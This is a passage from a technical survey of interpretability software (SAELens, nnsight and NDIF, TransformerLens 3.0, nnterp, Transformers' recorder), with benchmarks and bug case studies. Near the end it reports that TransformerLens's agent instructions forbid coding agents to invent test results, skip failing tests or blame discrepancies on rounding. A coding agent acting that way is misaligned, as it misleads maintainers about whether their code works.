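Other software could have replaced SAELens' training code. Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, OpenMOSS and others wrote their own, and the largest public collections of sparse autoencoders were trained with Google's. A student with one graphics card would have had more trouble without SAELens, but could have used dictionary_learning or Sparsify. SAELens saved such users some work and probably some failed runs.

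The catalogue is harder to replace because it lets one person solve the loading problem for everyone. Without it, every user would have to write a loader for every release. A competent programmer could write one in an afternoon, since loading a published SAE takes little more than the two equations at the start of this section, but each loader would be another chance to subtract a bias twice or attach the SAE to the wrong layer. The catalogue also becomes more useful with each release added, so publishers who train with other software still have a reason to support it.

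If SAELens had never existed, another library or Hugging Face itself might well have filled this role. Google would presumably still have published Gemma Scope, and other projects could have converted the weights themselves, as circuit-tracer does. The absence of SAELens would therefore most likely have caused some delay and a lot of duplicated work, particularly in comparisons that use SAEs from several sources.

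### How useful sparse autoencoders have been

The value of training and sharing SAEs depends on what researchers can learn from them, and the evidence since 2025 is mixed. The best results have come from exploration. Neuronpedia describes ten investigations in which Anthropic researchers used feature circuits to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found mechanisms for planning ahead, reasoning in several steps and suppressing invented answers, and tested them with interventions. These mechanisms would have been difficult to find with a method like DAS, which requires a hypothesis at the start.

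Even so, Hanna and colleagues point out that feature-circuit graphs often miss features that matter for attention, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. The graphs also contain error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. When much of the output depends on these nodes, the graph may not show the mechanism at all.

SAEs have done worse when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. In AxBench, Gemma Scope's SAEs were far less effective than prompting at steering the model, and they detected concepts less reliably than a difference in means, which takes a few lines of code. Even with Jørgensen and Hansen's better labels, steering with SAEs was less effective than prompting.

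The features may also depend partly on chance during training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and Poché and colleagues include stability among their measures of quality. McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on how to judge an SAE. One obstacle is that nobody knows which features a real model uses. According to Neuronpedia (2026), SAELens has since added SynthSAEBench, which tests SAEs on artificial data with about 16,000 known features.

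Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues are "less excited" about new designs and more interested in large circuits and in finding the causes of strange behaviour. They still thought it worth training and publishing a larger collection of SAEs than the first. One open problem they list is finding practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

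Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons can already give small circuits. If this holds widely, researchers could trace many circuits without training an SAE or a transcoder. The team's code still uses an adapted version of circuit-tracer's interface, which can display neurons as easily as features.

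## Studying very large models with nnsight

The largest model in Hanna and colleagues' circuit experiments had 14 billion parameters, while Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion. At 16-bit precision its weights take up 810 gigabytes, but a machine with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. PyTorch hooks work on a model this large, but only for someone who can load it. The nnsight team therefore built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) alongside its library. NDIF keeps large models loaded on a shared cluster, and researchers send it experiments written with nnsight.

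### The models researchers studied

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far research lagged behind the available models. They started from the 411 references in Ferrando and colleagues' primer and kept 184 papers that ran experiments on the internals of open-weight transformers. For each paper, they looked up the largest studied model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored under 40%. The median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in research in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

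These figures describe the field in 2024. A 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*, still relies on the same 184 papers, and nobody seems to have published a newer count.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that cost and engineering difficulties explain part of the gap. But researchers also choose small models because they are easier to analyze. Wang and colleagues had to sort through 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, and they still left its MLPs largely unexplained. A survey of published papers can't show how much each reason contributes to the gap.

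### An experiment as a graph

Hooks run in the same program as the model. To run an experiment on someone else's computer, nnsight originally described the experiment in an intervention graph and sent the graph there.

The graph has two kinds of nodes. Variable nodes stand for values, and apply nodes stand for operations. In the model's own graph, the operations are PyTorch modules. Edges connect only nodes of different kinds, because a value goes into an operation and an operation produces a value. Let $V$ and $A$ be the model's variable and apply nodes, and $V'$ and $A'$ those of the experiment. Two sets of edges join the graphs:

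$$\mathcal G \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal S \subseteq V' \times A.$$

The edges in $\mathcal G$ are getters, which carry a value from the model to an operation in the experiment. Those in $\mathcal S$ are setters, which carry a result back into one of the model's operations.

One of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' examples patches Llama-3.1-8B. Slightly condensed, and with the option that sends it to NDIF, it looks like this:

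```python
layer = lm.model.layers[5]
with lm.trace([colosseum, louvre], remote=True):
    layer.output[0][1, 6, :] = layer.output[0][0, 5, :]
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The two prompts are "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Louvre. A getter takes the output of layer 5. The experiment's own operations then copy the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" over the one at the last token of "Louvre". A setter passes the altered array to layer 6, and another getter collects the final output, in which the model completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

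The combined graph must not contain a cycle. An experiment can use the output of layer 5 to change the input of layer 20, but not the reverse in the same pass, because layer 20 can't run until layer 5 has finished. The reverse requires two passes, one to record layer 20's output and one to insert it at layer 5.

The paper's formal rule is stricter than it needs to be. It forbids any path from an operation that a setter changes to a value that a getter reads. If applied to every getter and setter in an experiment, it would rule out the example above, which changes the input of layer 6 and then reads the final output. The rule works if it applies only to getters and setters in the same edit.

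### From the user's computer to NDIF and back

With `remote=True`, the user's computer never loads the model's weights. nnsight downloads the configuration from Hugging Face and builds an empty copy of the model, whose parameters have shapes but no values. In the original design, reading `layer.output` inside the `trace` block returned a placeholder, and each operation on a placeholder added a node to the graph. nnsight could also test the operations on fake arrays that had only a shape and a data type, so the user could catch some mistakes before sending anything.

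At the end of the block, nnsight converted the graph to JSON, a common text format, and sent it to NDIF's web server, which queued the request for the chosen model. NDIF splits a model as large as Llama-3.1-405B into shards, each holding a slice of the parameters on a different graphics card. The first shard received the request and passed the complete graph to all the others.

The shards then ran the model, with ordinary PyTorch hooks on the modules used in the experiment. When the pass reached one of these modules, NDIF assembled the slices of the activation into a full array, ran the part of the graph that depended on it and split the result among the shards again. The user could therefore write the experiment as if the whole model were on one card. nnsight deleted each intermediate value once no remaining operation used it, unless the user had called `save()` on it. The first shard then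 put the saved values in storage and notified the user's computer, which downloaded them.

The more data a user saves, the longer the download takes. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-405B has 16,384 dimensions and the model has 126 layers, so saving the output of every layer for 1,000 tokens produces about 4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. At 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, downloading this would take more than a minute. If the user only needs a logit difference, NDIF can calculate it remotely and return a single number.

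A `session` block sends several forward passes as one request, so a later pass can use values from an earlier one without the user downloading them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code that uses sessions to train a linear probe on the 405-billion-parameter model and a LoRA adapter on a 70-billion-parameter one.

All of NDIF's users share the same loaded copy of a model. Anthropic's Garcon ran whatever code its users attached, so each user needed a separate copy. NDIF could share one because the graph kept each user's changes within that user's own run and left the stored parameters alone. Users still had to wait for one another, because the service handled one request at a time. In a test with up to 100 simulated users of Llama-3.1-8B, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

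### Ordinary Python inside the forward pass

Version 0.5, which NDIF (2025) announced in June 2025, removed the placeholders and let users run any code in the `trace` block. According to the project description of nnsight 0.8.4, from November 2026, the user's code now runs interleaved with the real forward pass. When the code accesses the output of layer 5, it pauses until the model has computed that output, then receives the actual array. The model pauses while the code works on the array, then continues to the next point the code needs to access.

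Users can now print an activation in the middle of a run, pass it to another Python library or test it with an `if` statement. With the graph, Python reached the `if` before the value existed. But users have to write their code in the order the model computes values. The old ban on cycles still applies in this form, because users can't go back and change layer 5 after accessing layer 20.

The change weakened part of the argument for the graph. A server can check a list of known operations more easily than arbitrary Python, so NDIF now has to protect its users from one another differently, presumably by restricting what their code may do. The graph also didn't last as a format for storing and exchanging experiments, although nnsight kept the `trace` block and `remote=True`.

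Newer versions also let the user reach values inside a module, through a feature called `source`. It makes a modified copy of the module's `forward` function, in which the user can read or replace the input and output of every function call. Printing `module.source` shows the available points. In the Hugging Face version of GPT-2, the attention module calls a separate attention function, and opening that function in the same way gives access to the attention weights between the softmax and the multiplication by $V$. The user has to load the model with its plain implementation of attention, because the faster ones never store the weights as an array.

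This spares the researcher from maintaining an edited copy by hand, but the names in `source` come from the model's own code and can change when its developers rewrite it. Output formats also depend on that code and can change with it. According to the nnsight documentation, a GPT-2 layer returns a plain array, while some other modules, such as attention, return a tuple. nnsight users therefore still need to know details that TransformerLens hides behind its common names.

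### Speed on a researcher's own machine

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared nnsight without NDIF with three other libraries. They timed how long each took to load a model and to patch activations in one batch of 32 IOI sentences, on a machine with four H100 data-centre cards. The times are in seconds:

| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
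|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.15 | 6.11 | 4.53 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.14 | 6.26 | 5.74 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 8.99 | 21.56 | 20.63 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.53 | 6.35 | 5.99 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

Patching times on the two larger models differ by at most 0.02 seconds between libraries. On GPT2-XL, TransformerLens took almost three times as long as the others, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues don't explain why. It also took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converts the weights to its standard format. For Llama, this adds about 15 seconds, but a researcher only has to load the model once per session.

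Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that people with their own hardware should choose a library based on its usability, features and fit with their existing work. The comparison also shows that nnsight's interface is no faster than a small helper package like baukit.

### When remote execution is faster

The next test compared the same kind of machine with NDIF. It used OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Again, the times are in seconds:

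| OPT model | Load locally | Patch locally | Set up on NDIF | Patch on NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, remote execution saves time for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. Loading and patching a 2.7-billion-parameter model took a total of 1.99 seconds locally and 0.85 seconds remotely on NDIF.

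All of this gain comes from skipping the loading step. The patching itself was slower on NDIF for every model, by 0.3 to 0.9 seconds per batch, because the request and the results travel over the network. A researcher who kept the model loaded locally would catch up with NDIF by the 28th batch for the 66-billion-parameter model and by the 17th for the 13-billion-parameter model. Remote execution therefore suits short experiments and people who can't load the model at all. Local execution is faster for long experiments on a machine that is large enough.

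Petals, an earlier system, also gives people access to models they can't load themselves. Its users pool their computers, each of which holds some of a model's layers, and the hidden states travel from one to the next. To intervene, a user receives the hidden states of a chosen layer, changes them locally and sends them back. The basic interface gives access only to the residual stream between layers. On the same hardware and network, Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at running a model without interventions, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it made the change and calculated the logit difference on the server.

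### Studies that ran on NDIF

In December 2024, NDIF offered researchers free access to Llama-3.1-405B in exchange for testing it, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank "many early testers" of this pilot. At least one published study, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), has since used the model on NDIF. It examines how models keep track of what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, two people each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

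The team patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, using activations from a second story that had the people and containers in reverse order and different drinks. Suppose the right answer is "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. In Llama-3-70B, patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the answer. Patching at layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", the other drink in the original story. At those layers, the vector apparently contains a pointer to the first or second drink, and the model looks up the drink itself a few layers later.

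Prakash and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter model and a smaller one on two 80-gigabyte GPUs of their own. They used NDIF only for Llama-3.1-405B, at 8-bit precision, and report those results in an appendix. NDIF let them check their finding on a model more than five times as large, but they did not need it for their main experiments. Several members of the team helped to build nnsight and NDIF, so the study provides little evidence of how easily outsiders could do the same.

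Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, relied on NDIF more heavily. They ran most of their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B through the service, usually with ten maths problems. To see which layers build on each other, they skipped a layer $s$ by passing its input on unchanged. They then measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed:

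$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l\rVert}.$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\bar h_l$ is the same quantity in the run without layer $s$. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the later layers and almost none on the processing of later tokens, but the layers in the second half still mattered for predicting the next token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the model's current prediction. They found no sign that the model uses more of its layers on harder problems.

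Prakash and colleagues' setup shows that a 70-billion-parameter model fits on two large GPUs, which a Stanford group could probably have obtained. Manning and Potts had also helped develop pyvene, so their group had its own library for local interventions. They still used nnsight and NDIF, which suggests that a hosted model is convenient even for researchers who may not need one.

How many other studies depended on the service is unclear. In April 2026, NDIF counted 32 papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF". But on the same page, NDIF asks people to report work that used either NDIF or nnsight, so some of the 32 may have used only the library on local machines.

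By 2026, there were other ways to study the 405-billion-parameter model. For *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, an independent researcher rented a machine with eight H100 cards, added a vector for a concept such as love to the residual stream, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In earlier work by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. Llama-3.1-405B never did so in 400 trials.

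The researcher used vllm-lens instead of nnsight. vllm-lens is an add-on for intervening in models that run on vLLM, a fast inference program. The budget allowed only two concepts and 8-bit weights, and the researcher lists the reduced precision as a possible reason for the negative result. Using NDIF would have avoided the rental cost, but it might not have resolved the doubt about precision, since Prakash and colleagues also worked with an 8-bit version there.

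NDIF's users depend on the models it hosts. In 2025, NDIF began a pilot that let selected users try many more models remotely, and by April 2026 it offered deployment on demand, according to its web page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The largest model featured on that page was still Llama-3.1-405B.

### The interface without the shared computers

On a local machine, nnsight mainly saves bookkeeping. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, the team's post to PyTorch's developers, describes an experiment in which an early user set ten neurons in five layers of Llama-2-7B to 5. The batch contains each prompt twice, and the code changes only the second copies, so one pass gives both the normal and the altered answers. A short loop inside the `trace` block makes all the changes. With hooks, the user would have to register five functions and remove them afterwards,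 which is more tedious but no harder than the three-neuron edit of Llama-3.1-8B.

Some researchers still prefer hooks for this kind of work. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a patching study of four sizes of Qwen3. The study patches the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream separately at every layer, for 215 cases in which the model's answer changed. The researchers avoided both TransformerLens and nnsight so that their code would work with any Llama-style model from Hugging Face without rewriting the model. That is a good reason to avoid the original TransformerLens, which reimplements each model, but nnsight wraps Hugging Face models as they are. The researchers may have seen no need for another library when they used only three hooks per layer.

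A European pilot gives some direct evidence of how users value the two parts. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (*eDIF*, 2025) set up their own copy of NDIF in Germany with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. They chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants, partly for their stated need for heavy computation, and gave them free access for about six weeks. The participants particularly valued remote execution and often preferred nnsight to TransformerLens because of it. They also liked that nnsight fits into ordinary PyTorch code.

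About half of respondents estimated that the system saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and another third estimated 30% to 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, and the percentages could have come from as few as six respondents. Users also reported crashes and waits of up to 30 minutes to download activations.

The researchers in the pilot could use a 70-billion-parameter model for free but did so only occasionally. They worked mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary laptop. The pilot was small and offered few models, but it suggests that a lack of hardware explains only part of the gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found.

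## Supporting new models and the redesign of TransformerLens

Missing software support can also keep researchers on older models. The original TransformerLens only supported models that contributors had rewritten for the library, and new models came out faster than contributors could add them. In April 2026, the maintainers replaced this design with one that runs Hugging Face's own model code. Adding a model now takes much less work, but changes in Hugging Face's code can break the library.

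### One implementation for every model

The original class, `HookedTransformer`, was a single transformer implementation with settings for differences between models, such as the type of normalisation. To add a model family, a contributor converted its weights to the library's format and extended the shared code to cover anything new. Because models shared this implementation, experiment code written for GPT-2 could also run on Llama.

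*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls adding models the "single biggest pain point" of this design. Jonah Larson, who became the library's primary maintainer in February 2026, writes that it supported about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out and that requests for others kept piling up. His predecessor, Meyer, put the number of individual models at about 200 in *transformerlens bridge funding*.

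Rewriting a model could also introduce errors. Version 2.9.0 of TransformerLens made several models behave more like their originals in Transformers, according to its release notes. TransformerLens' *Releases* records a later correction to how Llama models encode each token's position. Anyone who used an affected version may have studied a slightly different model from the published one.

### Folding LayerNorm into the next layer

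Some differences from the original models were deliberate. In GPT-2, every attention block and MLP reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm. This step subtracts the mean of the vector and divides by its standard deviation, which gives a normalised vector $z$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. If the next step is a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $c$, the scale and shift can become part of that layer:

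$$W(\gamma \odot z + \beta) + c = W'z + c', \qquad W' = W\,\text{diag}(\gamma), \qquad c' = c + W\beta.$$

Suppose the LayerNorm receives the vector (3, 1). The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so $z$ is (1, −1). Let $\gamma$ be (2, 0.5), $\beta$ be (0.1, 0.3), $W$ be (1, 2) and $c$ be 0. The scale and shift turn $z$ into (2.1, −0.2), and the linear layer returns 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7. After folding, $W'$ is (2, 1) and $c'$ is 0.7. The layer now returns 2 − 1 + 0.7, which is also 1.7.

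`HookedTransformer` then centred the folded weights. The entries of $z$ always add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every weight leaves the output unchanged. Subtracting the average weight, 1.5, gives (0.5, −0.5). These processed weights correctly show that increasing the second input would lower the output, whereas the original weights, (1, 2), suggest that it would raise it. For the input (1, 3), the layer returns −0.3.

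Circuit researchers often rely on reading weights this way, as Wang and colleagues did to test whether name mover heads copy names. According to the *further comments* in TransformerLens' source code, it never makes sense to treat the LayerNorm's scale and the next layer's weights as separate objects. After folding, the only nonlinear part of LayerNorm is the division by the standard deviation. Researchers often treat this divisor as a constant for each token, which lets them split a logit into a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLPs.

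The library made three similar changes by default or on request:

- It removed the mean from everything that a component writes to the residual stream, since every LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. The notes' author admits to having "no idea" why this is useful.
- It centred the final matrix so that the logits average zero. This shifts all the logits for a token equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.
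- It could move the constant part of each head's values into the bias of the whole attention block. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so this part adds the same vector wherever the head looks.

### Where the numbers diverge

In exact arithmetic, all these changes preserve the model's predictions, but computers round, and the processed model rounds different numbers from the original. The resulting error is usually tiny. It can grow in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, or experts, because a small error can change which experts the model chooses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral, one such model, at 16-bit precision, where the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible beside the logit difference of 3.56 in the IOI study, although a token sent to the wrong expert could have a much larger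 error.

Small discrepancies can also come from bugs. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* warns developers not to dismiss them as rounding, because bugs and rounding errors look the same until measured. It suggests repeating the calculation at 64-bit precision, which should nearly eliminate rounding errors but leave discrepancies caused by bugs about the same size.

Using folded weights with another tool designed for the original weights causes a larger error. Tuned Lens, for example, estimates a model's prediction at each layer, and according to its documentation, users should load GPT-2 with folding switched off. The tool applies the final LayerNorm itself, so a folded model would get the scale and shift twice. In the example above, applying them again before the folded weights (2, 1) would give 4.7 instead of 1.7.

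### Wrapping Hugging Face's code

TransformerLens 3.0, which Larson announced on 17 April 2026, introduced a class called `TransformerBridge`. It loads the Hugging Face model and uses an architecture adapter to attach hook points to it. An adapter maps a model family's own component names onto a common set. Condensed from TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, the main part of a Llama adapter looks like this:

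```python
self.component_mapping = {
    "embed": EmbeddingBridge(name="model.embed_tokens"),
    "blocks": BlockBridge(name="model.layers", submodules={
        "ln1": RMSNormalizationBridge(name="input_layernorm", ...),
        "attn": PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge(name="self_attn", ...),
        "mlp": GatedMLPBridge(name="mlp", ...)}),
    "unembed": UnembeddingBridge(name="lm_head", ...),
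}
```

The names on the left are TransformerLens's, and the strings after `name=` are Hugging Face's. The adapter also records architectural details, such as the type of normalisation, and contains rules for rearranging the weights. TransformerLens's *Contributing* calls the work "mostly bookkeeping". A contributor still has to read the model's code closely, because a wrong assumption about one component can waste much of the work that follows.

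Larson reports that version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models. The 9,000 are separate models on Hugging Face's hub, many of which share an architecture and therefore an adapter. In September 2026, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* listed more than 140 architecture families and 15,000 models.

According to the project's records for July 2026, the developers had individually verified 1,109 of the 15,585 supported models, or about 7%. Meyer had described the support in an earlier test version as "hypothetical". A model that shares an architecture with a verified one will usually work, but researchers should still check the model before publishing results.

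### What changed for users

`TransformerBridge` leaves the weights as they are, so its activations and logits match Hugging Face's by default. Users who want the old processing request it with a separate call:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The quick brown fox")
```

Without the second line, an analysis that assumes folded weights will still run but may give different numbers. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. The hook points also have new names, such as `blocks.0.hook_in` instead of `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, but the old names still work.

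Version 3.0 initially dropped the setting for splitting a model across several GPUs, which large models need. By September, the developers had added multi-GPU loading to the new class.

The maintainers deprecated `HookedTransformer` in the same release. Larson wrote that they intended to remove it in the next major version, and TransformerLens' *Model Tables* now states that they plan to do so. Until then, old research code should continue to run, but with less protection against new bugs, because the developers have suspended the old class's end-to-end tests, according to TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for coding agents.

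The new design still reimplements some of the models' calculations. For many architectures, the bridge recomputes attention in its own code, apparently so that users can reach its intermediate values. That code originally applied Llama's method of encoding position to every model. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 pairs the numbers in each vector differently, so its logits were wrong by up to 13.6 until the developers corrected the code. For other unusual architectures, the bridge leaves attention entirely to Hugging Face's code and puts hook points around it.

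### A tuple becomes a tensor

One drawback of using Hugging Face's code directly is that module names differ between models. GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`, so code written with hooks or nnsight for one model fails on the other. This failure is at least easy to notice, because Python raises an error for the missing name.

In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began returning their output as a plain tensor (PyTorch's term for an array) instead of inside a tuple. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though he does not list them.

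The causal tracing hook for GPT-2 shows how such a bug can stay hidden. Its main line was

```python
output[0][1:, 3] = output[0][0, 3]
```

When `output` is a tuple, this line restores the clean vector at token 3 in the noisy sentences. When `output` is the array itself, `output[0]` is only the first sentence, so the same line copies the fourth number in the first token's vector into the vectors of all the later tokens in that sentence. Python raises no error. The line damages the clean run and doesn't restore the noisy runs, so the researcher could conclude that layer 15 has no effect.

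Anyone who knows about the change can handle it with one extra line that checks for a tuple. The original TransformerLens avoided the problem because it ran models on its own code, which didn't depend on the format of Hugging Face's layers.

### What nnterp renames and checks

Clément Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives components the same names across models. For GPT-2, it renames `transformer.h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and the final LayerNorm to `ln_final`. The expression `model.layers_output[5]` then returns the output of layer 5 in any supported model, always as an array, even if the underlying layer uses a tuple. The original names remain available. For a model that nnterp does not already cover, the user can supply the name of each component.

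When a user loads a model, nnterp runs four checks:

1. The outputs of the modules have the expected shapes.
2. The attention weights for each token sum to 1, if the user has enabled access to them.
3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality, which presumably means that the change affects only what the model computes afterwards.

According to Dumas, these checks caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day of its release. He presents them as sanity checks and warns that they can miss subtler bugs. For example, an intervention at the wrong layer would still change the output, so it could pass the third check.

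nnterp worked with more than 50 models when Dumas published the paper, but offered less detail than TransformerLens. It gave access to the inputs and outputs of layers, attention blocks and MLPs, and to attention weights in most models. Queries, keys, values and individual neurons were still on his list of future work. Access to attention weights relies on nnsight's `source` feature and is just as sensitive to changes in Hugging Face's code.

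Since version 3.0, TransformerLens has had much the same structure as nnterp. Both wrap Hugging Face's model and give its components names that stay the same across models. Researchers can therefore easily move an experiment between models within one library, but they have to translate it to use the other because the two libraries use different names. For example, `blocks.5.attn` in TransformerLens is `layers[5].self_attn` in nnterp.

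TransformerLens now also has to keep up with changes to Hugging Face Transformers. Its instructions for coding agents warn that every minor release of Transformers can break adapters. The move to version 5 removed functions that some models' code still needed. The *transformer_lens.model_bridge.compat module* describes how TransformerLens restores them by altering the installed copy of Transformers for the rest of the Python session. A mistake in one of these repairs could therefore affect other models loaded in the same session. The maintainers used to rewrite each new model once. They now write less for each model but have to retest the adapters whenever Transformers changes.

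### Adapters written by coding agents

Coding agents have begun to do much of this work. In April 2026, Larson was building a tool that would use Claude to draft an adapter from a model's Hugging Face identifier, and he hoped to eventually automate the whole process. The repository now includes an `/add-model-support` command for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

By July 2026, agents could contribute to large updates. One from that month, with Claude Fable 5 recorded as co-author, added more than 50 adapters for language, vision and audio models, along with several architectures that don't use ordinary attention. In one round of tests on 67 additional models, 46 passed. Some of the rest ran out of time, and others had faulty published files or still needed a further test.

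The work also uncovered faults in existing code. One could leave the bridge's attention code in training mode, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero, so the same prompt could give different results on each run.

The new adapters had bugs too, and the first tests missed some of them. The adapter for AFMoE, an architecture from the company Arcee, got perfect scores for weight processing on a tiny model with random weights. On a real model with 6 billion parameters, folding raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.34 to 10.87. The folding code didn't account for AFMoE also normalising the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream. Three of the four groups of tests still passed because they used unprocessed weights. The developers then disabled folding for AFMoE.

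A later code review found two more errors in weight processing. One crashed GLM models, and the other made StarCoder2 models give slightly wrong probabilities. The automatic tests had missed both because they were run for the update without the comparison to the old `HookedTransformer`, and skipping that comparison also switched off the relevant checks.

Verification was harder for very large models. The test machine could handle models of up to about 10 billion parameters, so the developers relied on tiny versions with random weights for architectures that exist only in larger sizes. The AFMoE case shows that such a test can miss a serious error. The adapters for these models would also be the most expensive for a researcher to check.

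The update's record doesn't show how much labour the agent saved, because it omits the hours people spent on the update and the cost of running the model. The update added more architectures than version 3.0 had supported after over a year of development, but that time also went into designing the bridge, and many of the new adapters are short variations on earlier ones.

Agents could also reduce the need for a library by writing hooks for each experiment. vLLM-Lens, the add-on that the independent researcher used on Llama-3.1-405B, relies on this to some extent. It supports a fixed set of operations, and users who want another kind of hook have to edit its source code, which should be "easy enough for coding agents" according to the project description. No published trial seems to have compared agents working with and without an interpretability library.

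If agents do make hooks almost effortless to write, it will matter less that the libraries save typing. Someone would still have to notice when a hook runs without errors but changes the wrong numbers. With a shared adapter, one person can find such a mistake and correct it for everyone, whereas hooks written for a single project need their own tests. TransformerLens's maintainers seem to expect agents to be careless about such checks, since their instructions forbid agents to invent test results, skip failing tests or blame a discrepancy on rounding without evidence.

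## What Transformers, vLLM and Captum took over

While TransformerLens was moving onto Hugging Face's code, Transformers gained features that resemble parts of TransformerLens. Since 2026, users of vLLM, a fast inference program, have been able to save hidden states. Captum can now explain the answers of language models. Most of these additions let researchers read activations but not change them. Their developers mostly had other purposes, such as simpler code or faster text generation.

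### Transformers' output recorder

Transformers could return hidden states and attention weights before any of the four libraries existed, but each model had its own code for this. The model's `forward` function checked which values the user had asked for, added each layer's result to a tuple and returned it at the end. According to the Transformers documentation, decorators now collect and return these values. A Python decorator wraps a function in extra code that can run before and after it.

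The developer of a model lists the components that users can record. Slightly condensed, the documentation's example looks like this:

```python
class MyPreTrainedModel(PreTrainedModel):
    _can_record_outputs = {
        "hidden_states": MyDecoderBlock,
        "attentions": MyAttention,
        "cross_attentions": OutputRecorder(
            MyAttention, layer_name="crossattention", index=1),
    }
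```

The left side lists the names of fields in the model's output, and the right side lists module classes. If a user runs the model with `output_attentions=True`, the decorator `capture_outputs` uses ordinary forward hooks to collect the output of every `MyAttention` module. It keeps the second item of each output, the attention weights, and adds them to the model's result. `OutputRecorder` handles less regular cases. Here it separates two kinds of attention that share one class by the name of the attribute that holds the module.

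The recorder probably arrived in version 4.54.0. According to the release notes of 25 July (Transformers, 2025), which do not name the recorder, the developers removed the handling of `output_attentions` and `output_hidden_states` from the models and replaced it with "a better utility".

In the same version, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a plain tensor instead of a tuple, the change that silently broke many people's hooks. The two changes are probably connected, because layers no longer needed the tuple to pass attention weights along with the residual stream once the recorder collected the weights directly. If so, a feature that made activations easier to read for most users also damaged the experiments of researchers who had written their own hooks.

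### The rewrite of February 2026

At first, the recorder temporarily replaced the `forward` functions it needed to observe instead of using hooks. It went through all the modules to do this on every run of the model, and restored the functions afterwards. Cyrilvallez (2026), a Transformers developer, explains in *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* why this failed when two threads ran the same model at once. Each thread replaced functions that the other was using, so the recorded values were wrong and memory use kept growing. Simple web demos often run a model on several threads, so the fault could affect ordinary users.

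Cyrilvallez's rewrite, which the maintainers accepted on 6 February 2026, installs forward hooks the first time a user asks for a recording. The hooks then stay in place but do nothing until the next request. Each thread collects its values separately, except in models compiled with PyTorch's `torch.compile`, where threads can still interfere with each other. With the rewrite, a short forward pass of Llama-3.1-8B that returned attention weights took 34.1 milliseconds instead of 35.3.

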